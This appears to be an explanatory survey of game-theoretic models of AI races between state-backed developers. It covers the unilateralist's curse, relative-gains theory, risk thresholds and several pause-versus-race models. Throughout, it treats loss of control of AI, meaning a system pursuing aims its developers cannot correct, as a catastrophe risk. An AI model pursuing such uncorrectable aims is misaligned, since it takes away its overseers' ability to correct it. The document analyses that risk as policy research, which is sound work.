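# Government-backed AI developers and the pursuit of national advantage

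## State-backed developers and the decision to advance

Companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Governments pay for some of this work, buy its products, keep foreign competitors out of the market and occasionally tell a company what to build. A state-backed developer is an organisation that builds frontier AI and that a government funds, partly owns, contracts with, protects or directs. State backing is a matter of degree, and this deliberately broad definition includes both a government laboratory and a private firm whose only tie to the state is one defence contract.

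State-backed developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers in a race to get there: a rival may pull ahead, the rivalry may end in war, or people may lose control of the technology, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and cannot correct. A developer has to weigh the danger of being overtaken, which is a reason to hurry, against the danger of losing control, which is a reason to slow down. Government support can change how much weight the developer gives to each.

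### Forms of backing

Governments have at least eight ways of backing a developer:

- grants, which the developer never has to repay
- contracts, in which the government buys a system or pays for its development
- equity, a share of ownership, so that the state gains and loses with the firm
- guarantees, which are promises to pay lenders if the firm cannot
- cheap energy or compute (computing power), below the market price
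- protection from rivals, for instance a ban on a competitor's products or on its supply of chips
- legal shields, which limit what victims can claim after an accident
- direction, where the government sets the aims or orders the work.

A developer may receive several forms of state support at once, such as a defence contract, subsidised power for its data centre and a market closed to foreign competitors. Contracts are the easiest of these to document. The US Defense Department has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, though it may spend less. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites these awards as evidence that the government wants AI for military uses. State support makes it harder to distinguish a race between companies from a race between states. In most of the simulation games that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*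 (2024) describes, states raced each other through companies.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who want only what is good for the world can still cause harm if each of them is able to release a dangerous system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, so harmful steps happen too often. In their geoengineering example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

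Their model is short. The step has a true value V\*, which nobody knows. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, then one actor correctly refrains from a harmful step with probability F(−V\*), and the probability that at least one of the N goes ahead is

1 − F(−V\*)^N.

Suppose V\* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A lone actor then takes the harmful step about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one actor takes it is about 50% with four actors and about 58% with five. It rises even though no actor in the model is selfish or biased, because the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

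Because the problem comes from errors in the estimates, Bostrom and colleagues propose remedies that either improve the estimates or restrict who may act on them. The actors can pool what they know, or each can require a higher estimate before acting. If true values also follow a normal distribution around zero, four actors do best to wait for an estimate of 1 instead of acting on anything above 0. They can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, replied that institutions already provide much of this protection. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects can safely pass it on, because later stages of testing are meant to catch those effects. Armstrong expected institutions to help much less when a technology is new, carries a small chance of disaster and escapes regulation, and gave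 future AI as an example that combines all three.

All of this assumes that the actors share one goal. In the 2016 paper, the value of the step is its contribution to the common good, regardless of who takes it. In a note to an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) say that all the agents have "a single utility function". State backing breaks this assumption because Washington and Beijing value an American lead and a Chinese lead differently, however well each judges the dangers. The two governments could pool all their evidence, agree exactly on the probability of catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

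Another note in the working paper briefly discusses self-interested actors, whose interests may diverge from the common good or who may overestimate how much the step will benefit them. Pooling information corrects only the overestimate. Obeying national law does not help much either because, as the 2016 paper acknowledges, the nation with the most optimistic view of the step is then the most likely to permit it.

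### Absolute and relative advantage

Around 1990, scholars of international relations debated a version of the question of how much a government should mind a rival's success. Absolute advantage is how well off an actor is, regardless of how its rivals fare. Relative advantage is how far the actor is ahead of or behind a rival. An agreement that brings one country 25 units of some good and its partner 60 improves the first country's absolute position but worsens its relative one.

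Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, took the pessimistic side. No world government protects states from each other, so today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, with today's gains in hand. States are therefore "defensive positionalists", who will forgo large absolute gains to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Grieco put this into a formula. If V is a state's own payoff and W its partner's, the state's utility is

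U = V − k(W − V),

where k, always above zero, measures the state's sensitivity to gaps. A little rearranging gives U = (1 + k)V − kW, so the state values one unit taken from its partner at k/(1 + k) of a unit gained for itself. That ratio is the relative-concern weight, ψ. It runs from 0, for a state that ignores its rival, to 1, for a state that values a rival's loss as highly as an equal gain of its own.

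Grieco's formula is milder than his prose, as Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) showed with an example in which a state gains 25 and its partner gains 60. A state that refused every agreement in which its partner gained more would refuse this one. Under the formula, however, if k is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and it accepts. Lieshout's stronger objection is that Grieco left out the status quo. A state will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Similarly, a government that sufficiently fears a catastrophe for everyone could accept an AI agreement that leaves it somewhat behind.

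In 1991, two political scientists replied to the pessimists by asking when states have good reason to fear a partner's larger gains. Duncan Snidal argued that it depends on the number of states. If there are only two, any improvement in one's position is a setback for the other, but the concern weakens quickly as the number grows, because a state that turns down a profitable agreement with one neighbour falls behind all the others that accept theirs. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed the concern to the constraints states face, not to their preferences. He argued that it depends on whether a state can turn its gain into force against its partner. If war is too costly to be a real option, a state can tolerate its partner's larger gain. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay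 on the debate, concludes that concern for relative gains is an outcome to explain, and that both camps had assumed their answer.

AI meets Snidal's test fairly clearly, since two countries, the United States and China, lead the field. Powell's test is harder to apply. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect very advanced AI to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would deprive a nuclear power of its deterrent. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If they are right, a government would lose much less by coming second than talk of a race implies.

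### The risk threshold

A small piece of arithmetic brings these considerations together. Suppose that a developer gains G if it advances and all goes well, loses L if its advance ends in catastrophe, and loses R if it holds back and a rival takes the lead. Let p be the probability that its advance ends in catastrophe. Advancing is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and holding back is worth −R. The developer prefers to advance when

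(1 − p)G − pL > −R, which is to say when p < (G + R)/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the developer's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still prefers to advance. (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) builds a game between two states on a related threshold, which concerns the cost of a catastrophe.)

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Let G be 10 and L be 90. A developer with no rival to fear has R = 0 and a threshold of 10/100, or 10%. If the developer would lose 20 from a rival taking the lead, the threshold is 30/100, or 30%. If it also counts only half of L, because it expects others to bear the rest, the threshold is 30/55, or about 55%. A developer in this last position would accept more than five times as much risk as one with no rival to fear, even though the technology and its dangers are the same.

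Halving L is reasonable if debts and damages made up half of it, since a guarantee or a legal shield can relieve a developer of those. But no government can absorb the losses from a global catastrophe. A developer who would die in one along with everyone else has no reason to discount that part of L, unless they were never counting the harm to other people.

Different forms of state backing affect different terms in the formula. Grants, contracts and cheap power raise G because the developer keeps more of the gains from success. Protection from rivals has opposing effects, since a sheltered market raises G, but a ban that slows the rival also lowers R. State direction may have its largest effect on R, because a government may fear that coming second means losing a war, whereas a private firm would lose customers.

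If R equalled L, the threshold would be 100%, and the developer would advance at any risk short of certain ruin. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models states as if the two losses were equal, but concedes that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. R should therefore be smaller than L, and much smaller if L stands for human extinction. If L rises from 90 to 990 while G stays at 10 and R at 20, the threshold drops from 30% to 3%.

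The formula also overstates the case for advancing in one respect, because it leaves out the chance that a developer advances and still loses the race. If a safe advance secures the lead only half the time, and the developer otherwise suffers R, the 30% threshold falls to about 18%.

### When the rival may cause the catastrophe

So far holding back has been safe, if costly. But the rival's own advance may also end in catastrophe, with some probability q. Holding back is then worth −(1 − q)R − qL, and the threshold becomes

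(G + (1 − q)R + qL)/(G + L).

With G = 10, R = 20, L = 90 and q = 20%, the threshold is (10 + 16 + 18)/100, or 44%. As the catastrophe gets larger, the threshold now falls towards q rather than zero, and with L at 990 it is about 22%. A developer worried above all about catastrophe will therefore advance whenever it believes it is safer than its rival, and the two rivals may both believe this.

The calculation, like much of the argument for getting there first "because the others are reckless", depends on the assumption that advancing removes the rival's risk. This could be true if the first developer to succeed can stop everyone else, or if the rival gives up. If the rival continues, and its chance of disaster is independent of the developer's, the world has to survive both attempts. The chance of surviving the rival's attempt, 1 − q, then multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels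 out, so the threshold returns to 30%.

A third possibility is that only one of the two will finish and they are equally dangerous, so q = p. L then drops out, and the developer prefers to advance at any p below 100%. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a similar result in a model of rivals choosing when to deploy. In that model, if a catastrophe harms all players equally, the harm cancels out of the choice, so a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. This result requires that the player who waits face the same danger as the player who deploys. If waiting makes the catastrophe less likely, its size affects the choice again.

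In practice nobody knows p. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Errors in estimating p bring back the unilateralist's curse, and different thresholds make it worse. Suppose the true p is 40%, and four developers each estimate it with a normally distributed error of ten percentage points, advancing if their estimate is below their threshold. If all four have a threshold of 10%, the chance that at least one advances is about 0.5%. If all four have a threshold of 30%, it is about 50%. If one has a threshold of 30% and the other three have thresholds of 10%, it is 16%. Pooling their estimates would help if all four had a threshold of 30%, since the average would fall below 30% only about 2% of the time. It would not help if their thresholds were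 55%, because a developer who knew the true probability would still advance.

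## Race models in which states value being ahead

The risk threshold describes one developer's decision and takes the rival's behaviour as given. In a race, the rival does the same calculation, and each side's answer changes the other's. Game theorists have built several models of this situation, most of which solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices such that no player would do better by changing its own choice alone.

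### Enmity between rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that several later papers extend. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds its AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because the other teams never build an AI.

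A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins safely, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes an enmity of 0.4 as meaning that a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster.

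Enmity is the same quantity as the risk threshold. In the earlier example, success was worth 10, losing to a rival −20 and catastrophe −90. Losing to a rival was therefore 30 points worse than success, and catastrophe was 100 points worse. Enmity is the ratio of the two, 0.3, which matches that developer's threshold of 30%.

Greater enmity can lead teams to take fewer precautions. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity (e) is 0.5. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake by dropping to just under 0.4. The follower would then win safely about 40% of the time, which is worth 0.4, whereas staying behind is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. The follower therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to do the same. They stop when the leader's safety level reaches 0.4, because the follower would have to drop to 0.2 to overtake,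 and staying behind is also worth 0.2. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level halves and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all possible capabilities to get an overall risk, under three assumptions about what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

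| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk rises with enmity in every column, and usually with the number of teams. It is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team without this information can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win, while a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has a reason to cut them. Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk slightly. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 4, with e = 0.5) and teams know only their own strength, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team seldom beats four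 others.

The model is more useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk of disaster than for estimating that risk, so these percentages should not be read as forecasts. Nobody has measured μ for AI, and the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that no team can stop and wait.

The source of enmity between states matters for state backing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) names two sources. One is existing rivalry. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is the technology itself, which may be so powerful that coming second is dangerous. This is rarely true of a new tank or fighter jet.

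Bova and colleagues studied one way to lower enmity, in which every competitor promises part of any enormous profit to good causes. If all of them pledge half, and each thinks money going to those causes is 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31, and the leader in the example above raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64. The scheme requires a prize that the winner can divide, such as profits, and a government would find it hard to give up half of a military lead.

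### The RAND game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, replaced the teams with two countries and the sliding scale of safety with a single choice. The three work at RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. In their game, each country either stays on a baseline path or accelerates by moving resources from managing risk to making progress. The countries choose at the same time, and exactly one develops AGI.

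The country that builds the technology first receives A, and the other receives B, its gain from adopting what its rival has built. If both accelerate or both are cautious, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c, which covers misuse of the technology, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

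For illustration, let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.3. The table gives the expected payoff of the country choosing the row.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay cautious | 7 | 5.8 − c |
| Accelerate | 8.2 − c | 7 − c |

Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises the expected prize from 7 to 8.2 and costs c, so it pays if c is below 1.2. In symbols, a country accelerates when

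(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the first-mover advantage. If the inequality holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 1, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, and both end up with 6 instead of the 7 they could have had.

If c is more than 1.2, the countries face a coordination game. With c = 2, mutual caution gives each country 7, and a country that accelerated alone would get only 6.2. Mutual acceleration is also stable, since it gives each country 5 and one that slowed down alone would get 3.8. Accelerating is the best reply to an accelerating rival at any value of c, because the rival has already imposed the shared cost on everyone. A cautious country still bears that cost and is likelier to come second.

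In the coordination game, caution has the higher expected payoff for a country only if the probability that its rival will be cautious exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 60% when c = 2 and 10% when c = 12. Abraham and colleagues therefore put much of their hope in verification, meaning ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

They also assume that both governments agree about c. Suppose one puts it at 1 and the other at 2. The first accelerates whatever the second does, and the second also accelerates if it understands this. The less worried government's estimate therefore determines what both do, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

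The result that accelerating is always the best reply to an accelerating rival depends on c being a fixed shared cost that one accelerating country is enough to impose. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the example, caution becomes the best reply if the second country's acceleration would add more than 1.2 to that cost. Caution can also be the best reply if only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed. Staying cautious then gives the world a 30% chance of a safe AGI, and accelerating is the better reply only while c is below 4. Other models, including the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also give states self-interested reasons to pause.

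Tan, in whose model the cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out, objects that the RAND game describes the moment before a race begins, when mutual restraint is still possible. Tan argues that once the race is under way, each player should assume the other is accelerating. The two models give the same result in that case, since c also cancels in the right-hand column of the table, so the remaining dispute is whether that column already describes real rivals.

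In practice, countries can revise their plans many times before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a version of the game with repeated rounds. Each round has a fixed chance of producing AGI, and countries earn an interim return in any round that does not. Caution is easier to sustain if it brings high interim returns and if AGI is probably still far off.

Threats also help. Suppose both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose also that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and that interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. A country that cheats has a head start for only one round, so its expected gain is a tenth of 1.2, or 0.12, but it also brings c on itself. The threat therefore makes restraint stable at any c above 0.12. If cheating also brought in 1 extra unit of revenue in a round without AGI,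 c would have to exceed 1.02. The threat also depends on each country noticing within a round that the other has sped up, which is hard when the work happens inside a company's data centres.

### Putting concern for rank into the game

Each country in the RAND game cares only about its own payoff. Coming second is worse than coming first, but neither government minds how well the other does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a long paper mostly about the cost of checking AI's work, include the missing concern. They write a country's utility in a geopolitical contest as

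U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

and call ψ the rivalry coefficient. It is the relative-concern weight that a rescaling of Grieco's formula yields. They add the assumption that aligning AI with human intentions slows the growth of its capability. They conclude that both countries will push alignment down to the lowest workable level.

The conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but it does not depend on ψ. A country's alignment effort affects only its own capability in this formula, so a country with ψ = 0 would choose the same minimum. Countries choose the minimum because the utility function has no term for catastrophe, so they lose nothing from unsafe AI and have no reason to make AI safe.

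Studying the effect of concern for rank requires a game in which a country's choice changes its rival's payoff and a catastrophe reduces payoffs. The RAND game has both features. The derivation below, which appears in neither paper, adds ψ to that game.

Let each country maximise its own payoff minus ψ times its rival's. Accelerating past a cautious rival raises a country's own expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and lowers the rival's by the same amount, so the gain counts 1 + ψ times. The shared cost takes c from the country and also c from its rival. The country minds the first and, to the extent of ψ, welcomes the second, so the cost counts only 1 − ψ times. The country accelerates when

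(1 + ψ)(0.5 − x)(A − B) > (1 − ψ)c.

This version supposes that ψ covers everything, including the harm from a catastrophe. A different version lets ψ cover power but not survival. A government then resents its rival's gains from AGI, but takes no comfort in the rival's share of a disaster. It accelerates when

(1 + ψ)(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A, B and x as before, the highest shared cost at which a country would still accelerate past a cautious rival is:

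| ψ | ψ covers everything | ψ covers power only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 22.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | no limit | 2.4 |

The two readings of ψ diverge quickly. If ψ covers everything, a country that cares a great deal about rank will accept almost any catastrophe, because a loss that falls equally on both countries leaves their ranking unchanged. If ψ covers only power, even a country with the strongest possible concern for rank will accept only twice as much as one that is indifferent to it.

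For catastrophes that threaten a country's existence, the narrower reading is much more plausible. On Grieco's account, states value relative power as a means of surviving, so a destroyed state gains nothing from its enemy's destruction. The wider reading also has the absurd implication that a government with ψ = 1, the maximum, would be indifferent between mutual prosperity and mutual annihilation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) assume the narrower reading in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races for risky technologies. In their model, a shared disaster is always worse for a state than losing the race, and they expect the leaders of two rival powers to prefer the other's hegemony to the annihilation of both.

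Most accidents would not destroy anyone, however, and for these the wider reading is more plausible. If stolen AI tools let criminals cripple banks in both countries for a month, the balance of power would stay roughly the same, so a government preoccupied with rank might not care much. The shared cost c in the RAND game includes both such accidents and human extinction. If c is divided into a recoverable part and a fatal part, a government might discount only the recoverable part by 1 − ψ. It could then be sincerely concerned about extinction but still careless about lesser accidents.

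The losses from an accident may also be unequal. On the wider reading, a government with ψ = 0.5 that expected an accident to cause a loss of 3 for its own country and 6 for its rival would count its net loss as zero.

Even the narrower reading, in which ψ covers only power, makes cooperation more fragile. With c = 2, a country must be 60% confident in its rival's caution if ψ is 0, and 90% confident if ψ is 0.5. Mutual caution remains an equilibrium, but few governments are 90% confident that an adversary will be cautious.

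The size of the prize can matter much more than hostility. Under the narrower reading, raising ψ from 0 to 1 has the same effect on the decision as doubling A − B, but people could believe that A − B is far larger than that. Rendall and colleagues mention writers who think the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and Tan assumes that the second to reach AGI gets almost nothing. If A were 100 and B still 4, a country with no ill will towards its rival would accelerate at any shared cost below 19.2. A government that wants to calm a race might therefore achieve more by showing that the loser will share in the benefits than by improving diplomatic relations.

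State backing affects this calculation if it replaces a company's interest in profit with a government's interest in rank. No one has measured ψ for a government or shown that a defence contract passes it on to a contractor. Catalini and colleagues also apply the same coefficient to competing AI laboratories with no state involved, so in their model a private firm can care about rank too.

### What rivals know, and who is behind

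The RAND game gives both countries full knowledge and equal strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed both assumptions by generalising the Armstrong model. In the original, the team with the highest score always wins. In theirs, two states compete and luck plays a part. If kᵢ is state i's performance, its capability minus its safety level, then it beats state j with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

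The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 1, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time. When m is 10, the same lead raises that to about 88%. Decisiveness is low early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves a state's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's strength. Both states relax if they learn that the gap between them is wide, but cut corners on safety if they learn that it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is safer unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, secrecy becomes safer when the decisiveness parameter, m, reaches 6, a level at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the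 time. Armstrong and colleagues had warned of a curse of too much information, partly because they assumed a perfectly decisive race.

If this is right, sharing information about capabilities would help while progress is uncertain but could do harm once AGI is near. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that hype about rapid, certain progress can itself be dangerous, because states that believe they are in a decisive race will act on that belief.

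The paper illustrates its argument with four historical cases, of which the most instructive is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the true numbers, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the prediction that a state will take risks if it does not know its rival's strength and fears that its own position is weak. But a state that discovers it is far ahead should relax, and the United States instead had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

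Two of the paper's extensions are relevant to state-backed AI. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. In the first extension, the loser's tests can cause one too, and both states take less care because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Frontier AI probably resembles this case, because a company can lose control of a system without being the first to AGI. The second extension compares political systems. If autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy will take less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The premise rests on evidence that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war, and nobody knows whether it carries over to AI.

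Stafford and colleagues looked more closely at the state that is behind. In their model, two states acquire technical knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows or, unlike Armstrong's teams, wait. A version at the limit of the state's knowledge is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

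A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or could live with its rival's victory. The dangerous laggard is both hostile and fairly capable. It expects to lose if it plays safe, but its inferior technology might be good enough to win, so it deploys before it knows how to do so safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting across the field. The leader may hurry as well, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. The risk can fall if such a laggard catches up, because it then has a decent chance of winning with a version it understands.

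This seems to contradict the Armstrong model, in which a close race between teams that know each other's strength is the most dangerous kind. But Armstrong's teams race once, with fixed capabilities, so they can beat a close rival only by taking fewer precautions. In the later model, a state can also beat a close rival by learning faster, and it loses that chance if it causes a disaster first. The later model suits AI better if a few more months of research would make a system much safer; otherwise Armstrong's does. Laboratory experiments can test the prediction about laggards, at least for human players with small sums at stake.

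The finding complicates efforts to hold a rival back, such as the American restrictions of 2022 on selling advanced semiconductors to China, which Stafford and colleagues mention. In their model, such measures would make the world safer if they left the rival too far behind to compete, but would create a dangerous, frustrated laggard if they left it hostile and slightly behind. Stafford and colleagues do not recommend engineering gaps in either direction, and think reducing enmity may be more effective. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology, though this works only for some sizes of gap.

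Safety research can backfire in the same model. Suppose two states are holding back their most powerful systems because the risk is too great. A modest improvement in safety may persuade them to deploy, which raises the total risk. Economists call this risk compensation. Unlike in moral hazard, where someone else bears the loss, the state still bears the loss but thinks it less likely. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who would have deployed anyway, so safety research is most reliably useful when states are no longer holding back.

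### Countries that choose and firms that obey

Abraham and colleagues explicitly leave companies out of their model, assuming that each country sets its priorities and its companies follow. They list private firms among the players future work should add, and cite RAND colleagues who describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers.

The assumption is reasonable for a government laboratory or a company that depends on the state for money or chips, but much less so for firms with their own investors and customers. The American measures that the RAND report describes are mainly export controls and limits on investment, which affect what foreign competitors can buy but have little effect on how carefully an American company tests its models. One of the report's examples of urgency is commercial. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour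 weeks to win the race to AGI.

Companies can be more eager to race than their government. If both players in the RAND game were firms in the same country and the payoffs stayed the same, either firm would gain 1.2 by accelerating past the other, minus whatever part of c it had to bear. Their government would gain nothing, because one of its own firms would come first either way, and its citizens would bear the shared cost. The government would therefore want both firms to slow down, but they would race anyway, a conflict that is missed when the country is modeled as a single player.

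Companies can also be more cautious than the model allows. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mostly protect the firms already in the lead. Public support for a slowdown is easy for a chief executive to give, and it does not show that anyone has slowed down. But it is hard to reconcile with a model in which governments decide and companies just carry out their plans.

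Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report these events and ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without any government. Each firm in their model continuously chooses a speed between zero and full. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below full speed. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit is

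exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

with β smaller than α. The expression in brackets is the utility of Catalini and colleagues in different notation, with β/α in the place of ψ. The disaster, however, takes away a firm's own profits, and the rival's ruin is no consolation. This is the narrower reading of ψ, applied to companies.

The firms race when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can persist in between. As a rough illustration, suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. By the model's formulas, both firms then earn more from pacing than from racing if racing carries a constant disaster risk above 5% a year. The gain from racing together depends on α − β, so firms that mostly take business from each other gain little from it. Pacing is harder when progress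 can be hidden, because a firm that can conceal its most capable systems for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about the harm to society. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Applying them there requires more care when governments value being ahead, because a government could then forbid a slowdown that its own companies want. It could also enforce a slowdown that the companies want but cannot achieve alone, because each fears that the others won't slow down.

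## Models in which national interest favours holding back

Several recent papers answer the usual objection to a halt in AI development, which is that any state that stopped would lose the lead to one that continued. They assume that governments care only about their own countries, and look for conditions under which such a government would still hold back.

### Pausing or racing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, the philosopher Edward Roussel and six colleagues model two states trying to build superintelligence, each of which either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of finishing first, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses takes every precaution and may still finish first, in which case the technology is safe.

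A state's payoff is 1 if it finishes first safely, 1 − W if its rival does, and −C in a catastrophe. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win, and has no upper limit. Who finishes first depends on the capability gap between the states, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both make the same choice, the stronger state wins with probability

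1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a rival that pauses works like an extra 0.15 of capability. Suppose the states are equal, σ is 0.1, W is 1 and C is 2. A state that races alone then wins 82% of the time, and the payoffs of the state choosing the row are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state does best by copying its rival, as in the RAND game when the shared cost is high. But a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will too. If C were 8, 3% confidence would be enough.

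The table shows the ranges of C that lead to each outcome, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

| States | Both race | Each copies its rival | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| Equal, W = 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| Equal, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| One leads by 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

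Pausing becomes more attractive as catastrophe gets worse, as the winner's advantage shrinks, and as luck matters more, since racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. A gap between the states has a mixed effect. With C at 2 and a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both pause, so it has little reason to take risks. The laggard races, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Once C passes 3.6, however, the laggard pauses too, whereas equal states would still have a trust problem.

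W and C affect these outcomes only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which is the same quantity as enmity in the Armstrong model. The developer in the first risk-threshold example has an enmity of 0.3 and would face a trust problem against an equal rival. If it came to see catastrophe as eleven times worse, its enmity would fall to 0.03 and it would pause whatever its rival did.

The model may make pausing look better than it is. When both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk and no penalty for the delay. A real pause might leave some of the danger in place or postpone the benefits for decades. Because one of the two states always succeeds in the model, σ also does not quite measure doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, although the paper describes it that way.

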